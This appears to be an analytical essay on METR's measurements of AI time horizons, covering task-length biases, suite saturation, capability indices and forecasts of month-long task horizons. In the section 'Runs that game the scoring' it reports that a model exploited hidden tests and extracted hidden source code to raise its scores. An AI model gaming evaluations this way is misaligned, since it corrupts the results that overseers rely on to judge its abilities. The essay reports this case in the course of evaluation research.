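ErnestScribbler identified one bias that could change the trend but couldn't test it without more data from METR. If more skilled people attempted the harder tasks, METR has underestimated the length of those tasks relative to the easy ones, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. The effect on the long-run trend is probably modest. METR's task lengths span a factor of about 10,000, or a little over 13 doublings. If the estimates for the longest tasks should be doubled, with the correction shrinking evenly to nothing for the shortest, the range would grow by one doubling and the time it takes horizons to double would fall from 207 days to about 192.

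Failed human attempts have a larger effect when the definition of the horizon accounts for them. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes defining the horizon as the longest task at which an AI is still more reliable than METR's human contractors. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, while METR's 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period.

Much of that difference could come from how the new horizon is defined, as the task length at which the AI and the contractors have equal success rates. Both rates fall as tasks get longer, so a small shift in one curve can move the crossing point a long way. If both curves follow METR's formula and the human slope is 72% of the AI's, the crossing point moves 3.6 times as fast as the 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, which is also the ratio between the two doubling times. The measure also depends on the contractors' failure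 rates, which METR doesn't trust because its pay scheme encouraged people to give up early. Unlike the 50% horizon, it estimates when an AI becomes more reliable than a person at long tasks, but the estimate would need better human data to be credible.

### Messy tasks

Two tasks that take people the same time can differ in ways that matter to an AI. Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that make real work messier than most tests, such as a changing environment, a limited and irreplaceable resource, irreversible mistakes, and the need to coordinate in real time. Two contractors and a researcher marked which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had, and the number of properties was the task's messiness score.

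On HCAST, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about 8 percentage points relative to what the task's length would predict. Messiness explained about a quarter of the difference between predicted and actual success.

Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by 40 percentage points for both the messier and the less messy half of the tasks. METR takes this as evidence that messiness shortens time horizons without slowing their growth.

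The evidence covers only mildly messy work. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Messy tasks also tended to be long, which makes the effects of messiness and length hard to separate. METR chose the messiness properties partly because they seemed to trouble the models of the time, so they may predict performance less well for much earlier or later models. Kwa and colleagues accept that progress could be meaningfully slower on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

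In the 2025 paper, agents did especially badly when they had to guess a hidden mathematical function while limiting how many guesses they tested. This weakness has since shrunk. METR's later results include one such task, which Claude Opus 4.5 failed every time and Claude Opus 4.6 passed 83% of the time.

Tasks that require judgement are still difficult for AI models. METR's November 2026 update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer program can't easily mark either kind of work, so it is harder to train models on it with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts.

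If companies train AI mainly on tasks whose answers programs can check automatically, time horizons on those tasks can grow faster than AI's ability to do other work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where automatic checking is possible, but cautioned that progress on other kinds of work might not have sped up in the same way.

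### Other kinds of work

METR has applied its method to fields other than software. In its note on limitations, it reports that horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those for software, but horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models were bad at interpreting what they saw. A model with a two-hour software horizon would have a screen-based horizon of one to three minutes. METR puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

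A time horizon can be meaningful even in a field where it is much shorter than in others, but the method fails when human time doesn't predict AI success at all. As Nguyen and Fithian recount, METR found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success on questions about videos and doubted that a time horizon made sense there. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues that found a weak relationship across a broad range of workplace tasks.

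Human time can also be a poor measure of difficulty for an AI in software. SWE-Lancer is a collection of freelance programming jobs with real prices. A job's price should roughly reflect the hours it takes, but OpenAI found no correlation between price and a model's success rate. Thomas Kwa wrote for METR that the reason was still unknown.

Even where the method works, the resulting time horizon applies to a particular test. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* calculates horizons for mathematical programming puzzles but treats them as summaries of that benchmark, dependent on whose solving times the researchers use and which puzzles they include.

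METR's comparison across fields could still support the trend if horizons grew at similar rates on very different tests. In Transformer, Witkin objected that the tests aren't independent, because many of their human times are guesses, their tasks are unrealistic in similar ways, and AI companies train their models intensively for all of them. Agreement between the tests is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. METR concedes part of this objection. Companies can use reinforcement learning to train models on any task that a program can grade, so it is hard to make gradable tasks that don't overestimate how well models do in the real world.

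### Horizons without timing people

Extending the method to more fields and longer tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two human baselines for each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours each would require more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Some researchers have therefore tried to estimate human times without timing anyone.

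In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) apply item response theory to AI models' results to estimate the difficulty of tasks from several benchmarks together, including METR's. They then use the human times for METR's tasks to convert difficulty into minutes. Each additional unit of difficulty corresponds to 2.26 times as much human time, and the conversion explains 81% of the variation in the logarithm of METR's times. They can also apply it to benchmarks without precise human times, such as collections of cybersecurity challenges and machine learning competitions, without collecting new human baselines. They estimate that horizons double about every six months.

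This is only partly independent support for METR's trend, although they present it as independent. The minutes come from METR's baselines, and the argument for a straight-line conversion assumes the exponential growth that METR reported. The good fit on METR's tasks does support the straight line, but Nguyen and Fithian found a clear bend in the same relationship.

A bigger problem is that BRIDGE's conversion from AI difficulty to human time comes from software and research tasks. If a person can click through a menu in two minutes, but this is as hard for a model as a software task that takes a person 40 to 100 times as long, BRIDGE would estimate that the menu takes a person 80 to 200 minutes. The method works in a new field only if human time and AI difficulty are related as they are in software and research, which is what a human baseline would test.

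For WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine learning problems, four AI models estimated how long a typical AI researcher would need, without help from AI, to reach each of five scores on 17 tasks. Based on these estimates, time horizons rose from about 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, doubling every 4.8 months.

The models' estimates sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten. The benchmark's maker also estimated times for three of the tasks before seeing the models' answers, and these estimates were three to eight times lower. Lowering all the times to match made the horizons three to eight times shorter but changed the doubling time only slightly, to 5.7 months. The doubling time is again much less sensitive to the estimates than the horizons are, although nobody has timed a person on any of these tasks.

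WeirdML also provides a direct test of whether human time alone is enough to measure difficulty. If human time captured everything that makes a task hard, GPT-5 should have about the same horizon whether the target score was low or high, but its horizon was shorter for high scores. Errors in the estimated times could explain some of this. Another plausible explanation is that two tasks that take a person equally long can differ in difficulty for an AI. One might need a clever idea and very little code, while the other needs hours of routine programming, which would be much easier for an AI.

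## What happened when models could do most of the tasks

By early 2026, the best agents could complete most of METR's tasks. Most of the tasks behind the original horizons had taken people eight hours or less, so METR enlarged the suite in January. Soon afterwards, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the enlarged suite as "nearly saturated". A suite is saturated when models complete so many of its tasks that it can no longer measure them well. As a suite approaches that point, a horizon depends less on test results and more on assumptions about the shape of the curve.

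### Why estimates lose precision at the ceiling

To locate the point where an agent's fitted curve falls to 50%, METR needs shorter tasks that the agent mostly passes and longer ones that it mostly fails. Version 1.1 of the suite has 228 tasks, but only five take people 16 hours or more, and none takes more than 30 hours.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, came close to the end of this range. METR put its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5 to 66 hours. Its 80% horizon was only about 70 minutes. The two horizons give a β of about 0.6, so the curve falls slowly with task length and still gives a 37% chance of success on a 30-hour task. The suite therefore had no tasks long enough for METR to expect the model to fail nearly all of them.

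There are too few long tasks to show whether the 12-hour horizon is right. With the same slope, a 12-hour horizon implies a 46% success rate on 16-hour tasks, and a 24-hour horizon implies 56%. On five such tasks, the expected number of passes is 2.3 with the shorter horizon and 2.8 with the longer one.

Having many short tasks helps less than one might expect in estimating the horizon, because METR estimates the slope and the horizon together. A shallow curve that falls to 50% at a longer task length can fit the results on short tasks almost as well as a steep curve that falls to 50% at a shorter one. Only results on long tasks could rule out one of the curves.

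This also explains why the interval is lopsided. If a bootstrap sample happens to leave out the long tasks that the agent failed, few failures remain to lower the curve, and the estimated horizon becomes much longer. An agent that passed every task would have no finite horizon. For Opus 4.6, the estimate is 2.3 times the lower end of the interval, while the upper end is 5.5 times the estimate and more than twice the length of the longest task.

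In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's time horizon to be at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. On the same day, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this task suite. The intervals for the two models overlap almost completely. Because both models took the same test, the conclusion that Mythos Preview did better is safer than any estimate of how much better.

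### The penalty correction and other choices

The shortage of long tasks also made a small statistical mistake matter. METR's program fitted h and β to an agent's results with a penalty proportional to β², which statisticians use to keep a model from fitting noise. The penalty made every curve slightly flatter than the best fit to the data.

By flattening the curves, the penalty shortened the horizons of weak models and lengthened those of strong ones, which made progress look faster. A weak model fails most tasks because they are too long for it, and a flatter curve through mostly failures reaches 50% at a shorter task length. A strong model succeeds at most tasks, so flattening its curve moves the 50% point to a greater length.

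On 3 March 2026, METR reduced the penalty so far that it no longer has a practical effect. The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with Opus 4.6's falling from about 14 and a half hours to just under 12. The 80% horizons generally rose, because the flat curves had also dropped below 80% at too short a task length.

For METR, Alexander Barry then tested how much other reasonable choices would change the results. The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon under several of these choices. The figure for a shared slope is derived from Barry's results after rounding.

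| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| As first published, with the penalty | about 14 h 30 min |
| After the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope shared by all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Without the publicly available tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Without public tasks, and adjusted for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The shared slope has good support. Barry hid one task family at a time, fitted each kind of curve to the remaining results, and predicted how the models would do on the hidden tasks. METR's formula with a single slope for every model predicted best. Separate slopes for each model seem to add more noise than information. The original penalty pulled slopes towards zero, which made little sense, but pulling them towards their average improved the predictions.

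A handful of problems can have a large effect on a model's measured time horizon. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five of its RE-Bench machine learning problems. Leaving out the public tasks changes the 50% horizon by no more than 5 to 10% for most models, but cuts it by 40% for Opus 4.6, almost entirely because of RE-Bench. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had passed four of these problems in 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its attempts. Opus 4.6 passed three of the four every time and the other in 86% of attempts.

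Such a jump could mean that a model was trained on the answers. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did unusually well on other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program or model perform better. Barry concluded that the jump probably just shows how much a few tasks can affect one model's horizon.

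All the corrected figures in the table lie within METR's published interval, though the last is almost at the interval's lower end. Barry thought the choice of tasks added more uncertainty than the choice of formula. An update of a few hours in either direction was no longer informative to the chart's readers.

### Runs that game the scoring

Cheating also matters more when a model can do most of the tasks, because rescoring a few runs on long tasks can then change its measured horizon a lot. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same agent software. METR defines cheating as improving a score by exploiting bugs in the test environment, or by using methods the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, GPT-5.6 Sol put code in its intermediate submissions that revealed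 information about the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The model's horizon was 11.3 hours if METR counted such runs as failures, and too long to measure reliably if it counted them as successes. Counting a run as a failure can understate the model's ability, because a model that looks up the answer might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do.

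A better detector would catch cheating that now passes as success, but it wouldn't remove this ambiguity. METR thinks the wording of the agent's instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A horizon near the ceiling may therefore partly reflect how the evaluator set up the test.

### Testing with fewer, harder tasks

Some observers had expected that the old suite would no longer have tasks hard enough to measure new models. In March, Cotra doubted that METR's evaluation team could create enough new software tasks of a similar kind to measure agents' true horizons through the end of the year. She pointed out that agents had already written a web browser and a C compiler, jobs that would take a person weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than a simple reading of the agents' horizons would suggest. Because the jobs were very well specified, they are weak evidence about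 long projects in general. In April, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) suggested in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the most famous chart in AI might soon be obsolete.

METR began to look for models' limits more directly. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not put an upper bound on the model's abilities. METR said it would need more hard, ready-to-use tasks to set a bound from testing alone.

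Mythos 5 still sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poorly which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks. METR also thought the results were consistent with progress roughly on trend, based partly on a little additional evidence from Anthropic. Because the tests had reached their limit, METR had to rely more on its knowledge of earlier models and on what the developer chose to share.

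In September, METR (2026) used five tasks to test Claude Opus 5.5. One was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. Such tests can examine particular abilities in depth, but five tasks are far too few to fit a horizon curve.

### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's new results in a paper whose title describes the relevant capabilities as improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure". METR estimates that some tasks in the new suite, TH2, would take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR separately tested models on tasks that require judgement.

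*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can complete tasks that take a person about a working week. It also reports that the length of tasks the best models can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper, which covered models since 2019.

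Results from the two suites are broadly consistent. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, they would reach 40 hours in August. This is only a rough check, because the old estimate was very uncertain and the new suite contains different tasks. But it suggests that the old chart's trend did not simply break down once models could do most of the old tasks.

The new suite can measure longer time horizons than the old one, but its task lengths are less certain. According to Faisal, most of its human completion times are estimates. Timing people on week-long tasks would be extremely expensive, but METR's estimates for the old suite were less accurate than its timings.

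Consistently overestimating the length of the longest tasks would distort the recent trend in time horizons as well as their level. Suppose that METR's estimates were twice as long as they should be for tasks at the current frontier, but correct for tasks at the frontier a year earlier. One of the 3.3 doublings in between would then be an error, and the real doubling time would be about 5.1 months instead of 3.6.

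This affects any date predicted from the recent doubling time. The conclusion that horizons are growing quickly still holds, since even a doubling time of 5.1 months is shorter than the original trend's.

### Tasks that require judgement

Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Accounts of how well they did at another judgement task, designing new AI evaluations, seem to conflict. Newsroom America, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Faisal puts this slightly differently, saying that none were good enough for METR to use. The Newsroom America article also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR calls "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Newsroom America's two statements are hard to reconcile if the bar was the standard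 for a useful evaluation.

The most likely explanation is that the bar is a grading standard, and that a proposal that just meets it may still not be worth METR's time to run. If so, the best models improved markedly in a year but had not yet produced an evaluation that METR wanted, so the results don't show that they could already do this part of a METR researcher's job.

The change in grade can't be compared with the 3.6-month doubling, because the distance between "clearly below" and "borderline above" is unknown and the grades have no equivalent in hours. There are also few judgement tasks, so one unusual result can have a large effect. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify", and expects trends on them to remain difficult to establish.

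Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has studied AI evaluation, welcomed METR's more creative tests and was not surprised that models did worse on open-ended work. Including this work makes the update more relevant to real research than a longer set of programming jobs would have, but it also means METR no longer has a single number for everything it measures.

### Capability indices

Another way to measure models that can do most of the tasks is to combine many benchmarks into one score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for linking benchmarks of different difficulty. Epoch AI uses this method for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

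The formula is close to the one in item response theory:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise with capability. The method estimates all three from a large table of models and their benchmark scores, and it works even if some models haven't taken every benchmark.

Suppose a weak model scores 30% on an easy benchmark and a better one scores 80%. On a hard benchmark, the better model scores 20% and a third model scores 70%. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, each gap is about 2.2 units of capability. The third model is therefore about 4.5 units above the first, even if the first would score close to zero on the hard benchmark and the third close to 100% on the easy one. As long as researchers keep adding harder benchmarks that overlap with the old ones, the scale has no fixed upper limit.

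However, the units have no meaning outside the index. The predicted scores stay the same if you add 10 to every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty, or if you double them all and halve α. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. These scores rank the models but don't measure how long a task each could complete or how much work it could save, which a time horizon is meant to estimate in human terms.

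A single score also hides differences between fields. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics version of the index but scored 164 on the software engineering version, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Which model is ahead depends on the mix of benchmarks, which is less visible in one overall number than in a list of tasks. A high score doesn't guarantee good work either. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that neither of the two models that topped the ECI met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when doing Epoch AI's own work.

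Indices are better suited to detecting changes in pace. If a developer's best score rises by 10 points in one period and 19 in the next period of equal length, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the second period, whatever the index's zero point and unit size. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR made such an estimate using Anthropic's own index, AECI. METR cautioned that the cause of the acceleration was uncertain. The ratio is also valid only if a point represents the same improvement everywhere on the scale, and Lewis doubts that this is true of any measure of AI capability.

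METR's November update includes an index too, called MCI, alongside the time horizons. METR can use it to compare models without finding the exact point where a curve crosses 50%. Readers who want to know what a score means in human working time still need the horizon.

Some forecasters try to recover that meaning by converting ECI scores into time horizons. They can check the conversion against models that have both a score and a reliable horizon, but for the newest models they have to extrapolate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) cites one such reconstruction, which put the leading 80% horizon at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. Naam criticises such figures because OpenAI's and Google's data on their own staff's work imply horizons more than a hundred times shorter.

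The reconstruction also looks high by METR's own measurements. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about 70 minutes in February. Doubling every 3.6 months would have brought it to between four and five hours by September, about a sixth of the converted figure. The February estimate may have been too low, since failures on easy tasks had flattened the model's curve, but doubling it would still leave a threefold gap. An ECI score can rank models beyond the old suite's ceiling, but converting it to hours again means estimating a horizon in a range with few results to check it against.

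## The trend as a forecast

To get a date from METR's chart, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a target and a doubling time. Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's 50% horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. On a logarithmic scale, a straight line means exponential growth, and its slope gives the doubling time, T. The wait for any target is then:

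wait = T × log₂(target / starting horizon)

The base-2 logarithm of the ratio between two time horizons is the number of doublings between them. Going from a 5-hour horizon to a 40-hour one is an eightfold increase, or three doublings, so it would take 21 months if each doubling took seven.

Kwa and colleagues chose a working month of 167 hours as their target, partly because of what Ngo expected a one-month AGI could do. A month is also about when new employees begin to complete their onboarding and become useful, so an AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn the context of a job as they do.

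### Three doubling times

METR's main estimate of the doubling time has fallen twice. In the 2025 paper, it was 207 days, or about seven months, for models from 2019 to early 2025. In January 2026, METR estimated 131 days, or 4.3 months, for progress since 2023. Faisal reports a doubling time of 3.6 months for the results on newer models that Kinniment and colleagues published in November 2026.

These figures exaggerate how much progress has accelerated, because METR also changed how it made the estimate each time. For the January estimate, it left out the slow years before 2023 and used the larger suite of 228 tasks. METR found progress since 2023 to be about 20% faster than it had previously estimated, which explains only part of the drop from seven months to 4.3. Much of the rest comes from the choice of years. METR later corrected its statistical penalty, which would add only about a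 week to the January doubling time. For the November figure, METR used a new suite, in which most task lengths are estimates.

Progress seems to have sped up even on an unchanged set of tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that o3's horizon was further above the long-run trend than chance would easily explain (p = 0.006). In August 2025, Greenblatt put the doubling time on METR's suite at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He cautioned that the 2025 figure might reflect a single jump when o3 came out, followed by a return to roughly the old pace.

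### Dates for a month of work

Claude Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025 with a horizon of about 5 hours. A horizon of 167 hours is 33.4 times as long, which would take 5.06 doublings. The table gives the date when models would reach 167 hours at each doubling time, and how much later that would be if every horizon on the chart were really a tenth as long.

| Doubling time | 167-hour horizon | Delay from a tenfold error |
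|---|---|---|
| 7 months | November 2028 | 23 months |
| 4.3 months | September 2027 | 14 months |
| 3.6 months | June 2027 | 12 months |

If every horizon is wrong by the same factor of ten, the forecast date shifts by 3.3 doubling times, whatever the target. Other known errors are smaller. METR says the limited choice of tasks often makes a horizon uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, which shifts the date by one doubling time. The factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler calculated for a systematic error in the human times would move the date by about five months if horizons double every 4.3 months.

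An error in the doubling time matters more for distant targets. The fastest and slowest rates in the table give dates 17 months apart for a month of work, but 29 months apart for a work year of 2,000 hours.

Using a single model as the starting point also adds uncertainty. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 spans 3.5 doublings, which take 15 months at the middle rate. A line fitted to many models gives a steadier starting point.

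More recent results bring the dates closer together. If the best models reached 40 hours in October 2026, a month of work is about two doublings away. Models would reach it in late spring 2027 if the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and around the end of 2027 if it doubles every seven months.

### Will growth stay exponential?

All these dates depend on horizons continuing to grow exponentially. A different growth curve could change the dates by much more than a tenfold error in the level would. Depending on the curve, horizons might never reach 167 hours or might exceed any length within a few years.

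The main argument for an exponential is that it has described the past well. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that it fitted much better than a straight line in minutes or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a particular date. One possible explanation is that the computing power used for training grew at about the same rate as the horizons, three- to fourfold a year. If so, horizons should grow more slowly once companies expand their computing power more slowly, unless better algorithms make up the difference. Greenblatt expected the growth in computing power to start slowing around 2029.

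Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that the data supported a coming plateau about as well. They fitted an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential but eventually levels off:

h = γσ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here h is the time horizon, d is the model's release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how fast the curve rises and when. As before, σ is the logistic function. The curve is steepest at its inflection point, which Ge and colleagues estimated at 6 June 2025, eight months before their paper. Kwa and colleagues had also tried an S-curve but found an inflection point far in the future.

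The S-curve had a mean squared error of 27 on the horizons of 15 leading models, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But these errors are measured in minutes, so the comparison depends almost entirely on the latest models. A five-minute error counts the same for GPT-2, with its two-second horizon, as for a model with a two-hour horizon. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, which treats equal percentage errors alike. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the two fits weren't directly comparable, and that they had tested their curve only on the data used to fit it.

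Results from later models contradicted the simple S-curve. A curve of this form reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so an inflection in mid-2025, when the best models had horizons of a little under two hours, implies a ceiling of three to four hours. The paper is dated 9 February 2026. METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart 11 days later, and even the lower end of the model's corrected confidence interval is above five hours.

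Ge and colleagues also proposed a more complicated model, in which a horizon depends on two technologies:

h = γ₁b(1 + γ₂r)

The first, b, is the ability of the base model. The second, r, is the contribution of reasoning. It applies only to reasoning models, which companies train to work through a problem in writing before answering. OpenAI's o1 was an early example. Both follow S-curves, with inflection points in November 2024 for b and June 2026 for r. On this view, reasoning became the main source of growth as improvements to base models ran out, and growth will end when reasoning levels off too, unless there is another breakthrough.

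They also proved a more general result. If a capability is the product of several S-curves, one for each technology, with evenly spaced inflection points, its growth is exponential before the first inflection, slows as each technology levels off and stops after the last. A fixed set of technologies can therefore produce a slowdown but not an acceleration. Their model can match the faster progress since 2024 only because a new technology, reasoning, arrives along the way, and past horizons can't show whether another one is coming.

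Measurements from 2026 don't yet rule out the two-part model. Neither of its parts can double after its June 2026 inflection, so the model limits further growth in horizons to less than a factor of four, or two doublings. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more in May, and the working week reported in November is about 1.3 doublings longer than 16 hours. The two figures also come from different suites. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they should pass the model's limit early in 2027.

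### A temporary speed-up

Some forecasters accept that progress sped up but expect it to slow again. When reasoning models first appeared, companies used only a small share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, so they could increase that amount tenfold, and then tenfold again, without hugely increasing their total costs. Once reinforcement learning takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total computing power. Horizons might then go back to doubling about every seven months.

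Epoch AI compared eight kinds of curve on four measures of progress, including the logarithm of METR's 50% horizons. For each measure, it fitted the curves to early data, tested their predictions over the next six months, then added another AI model to the data and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, best described METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Because METR's horizons were measured on a logarithmic scale, this means that one exponential trend gave way to a faster one.

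On the fourth measure, based on WeirdML's machine learning problems, a single straight line fit best. WeirdML gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions, which may be why progress didn't speed up there. But the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to detect a change reliably. Companies also began using more computing power on each answer around the same time, so Epoch AI's study can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

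The longest horizon rose from 110 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, less than one doubling in seven months, which suggested that the slowdown might already have begun. Ge and colleagues' data ended there, but much longer estimates for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 followed within three months. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November 2026 gives no sign of a return to the old pace.

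Even a temporary speed-up would have a lasting effect. Over two years, horizons grow 116-fold if they double every 3.5 months and 11-fold if they double every seven. Two years of the faster growth would therefore make horizons about ten times as long as on the old trend, equivalent to two extra years of progress at the old pace.

### Faster than exponential

Growth is faster than exponential if each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling from Opus 4.5's five-hour horizon took 4.3 months and each later one took 10% less time than the last, models would reach a 167-hour horizon only slightly sooner, in 18 months instead of 22. But an infinite number of doublings would fit into 43 months, so the horizon would become infinite by the middle of 2029.

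Kwa and colleagues point out that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, because it could do tasks of any length. Someone who can manage a project for several months may already have the skills to manage one for several years. Greenblatt thinks that for people, longer tasks stop requiring new skills at a length of a few months, and that for AI this will happen at a greater length.

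In a related argument, Cotra suggests that an AI that could consistently do 80-hour tasks might be able to make progress on a project of any size, with some agents assigning work to others. Sharing one hour of debugging among several people would be almost impossible, but a month-long software project is much easier to divide, and many larger projects may be little more than collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. Cotra doubts that such delegation will fully work, because people do better when they understand the whole project. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

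If Cotra's argument is even partly right, horizons could grow faster than exponentially without AI improving any faster. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty rises little as tasks lengthen from 2 to 30 minutes. If it rises as little from two weeks to two months, a small improvement in ability could double the horizon several times.

The measurements so far don't show whether growth is faster than exponential. Epoch AI found that several steadily accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so it couldn't determine a precise growth rate. In August 2025, Greenblatt expected a doubling time of 170 days. He thought there was a 10 to 15% chance that accelerating growth would make doublings twice as fast on average before AI could do month-long tasks 80% of the time. He reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, put the chance at about 35%. The November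 doubling time of 3.6 months, or 110 days, means growth was about one and a half times as fast as Greenblatt expected. A one-time change of pace could explain this as well as continuing acceleration could.

### How the forecasts have done

The best models METR tested reportedly reached a time horizon of a working week, taken here as 40 hours in October 2026. The next table compares several forecasts with that figure. All of them except METR's trend were for other dates, so their October values are calculated from the growth each one implies.

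| Forecast | Implied 50% horizon in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Kwa and colleagues, 2025, central estimate | 6 hours |
| Greenblatt, August 2025 | 13 hours |
| Cotra, January 2026, median | 18 hours |
| METR's 4.3-month trend, starting from Opus 4.5 | 28 hours |
| Reported result | about 40 hours |

All of the forecasts were too low, and those that gave more weight to recent models came closer. The size of the errors is uncertain. If METR's estimated task lengths in the new suite are twice the true lengths, the real horizon was 20 hours, Cotra's forecast was nearly right, and METR's trend was too high.

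Kwa and colleagues expected a one-month horizon in mid-2029. Their paper puts the earliest likely date at mid-2028, but the latest is mid-2031 in one place and mid-2030 in another. They calculated the range by making 10,000 random changes to their data and extending the trend each time. The range leaves out future changes in the trend and differences between the tests and real work, which they considered the main sources of uncertainty.

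The range now looks too late. Starting from 40 hours in October 2026, models would reach a one-month horizon before mid-2028 unless horizons took about ten months or more to double. Kwa and colleagues also wrote that a one-month horizon could arrive in 2027, or even late 2026, if the faster pace of 2024 and 2025 continued. They had little confidence in this alternative, which relied on only seven leading models, but 2027 now looks more likely than their main estimate.

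Greenblatt's forecast of 170-day doublings implied a horizon of 80 hours, or two working weeks, around the start of 2028. If horizons doubled every 3.6 months, models would reach 80 hours early in 2027. He had become more cautious partly because horizons had fallen short of eight hours in August 2025, but Opus 4.6 passed eight hours only six months later.

Another of Greenblatt's forecasts could still prove accurate. He gave only about a 25% chance that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028. In February 2026, Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which was 7.2 doublings short of that target. At 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in spring 2028, or around the end of 2027 if Opus 4.6's true horizon was twice as long.

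In January, Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. Extending the long-run trend gave somewhat less than 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case progress had sped up. METR's suite had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours, and by March Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra then guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. If horizons were at 40 hours in October and doubled every 3.6 months, they would end the year at about 65 to 70 hours, well above her January median but short of her March guess.

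## From long tasks to automated AI research

Many forecasters who extend the trend in time horizons want to know when AI will be able to do AI research, because AI might then improve much faster. Their argument has four steps:

1. The time horizon on software tasks will reach some length, H.
2. An agent with a horizon of H can do the work of an AI company's programmers or researchers.
3. Automating that work speeds up AI progress.
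4. Reaching H therefore marks the start of much faster change.

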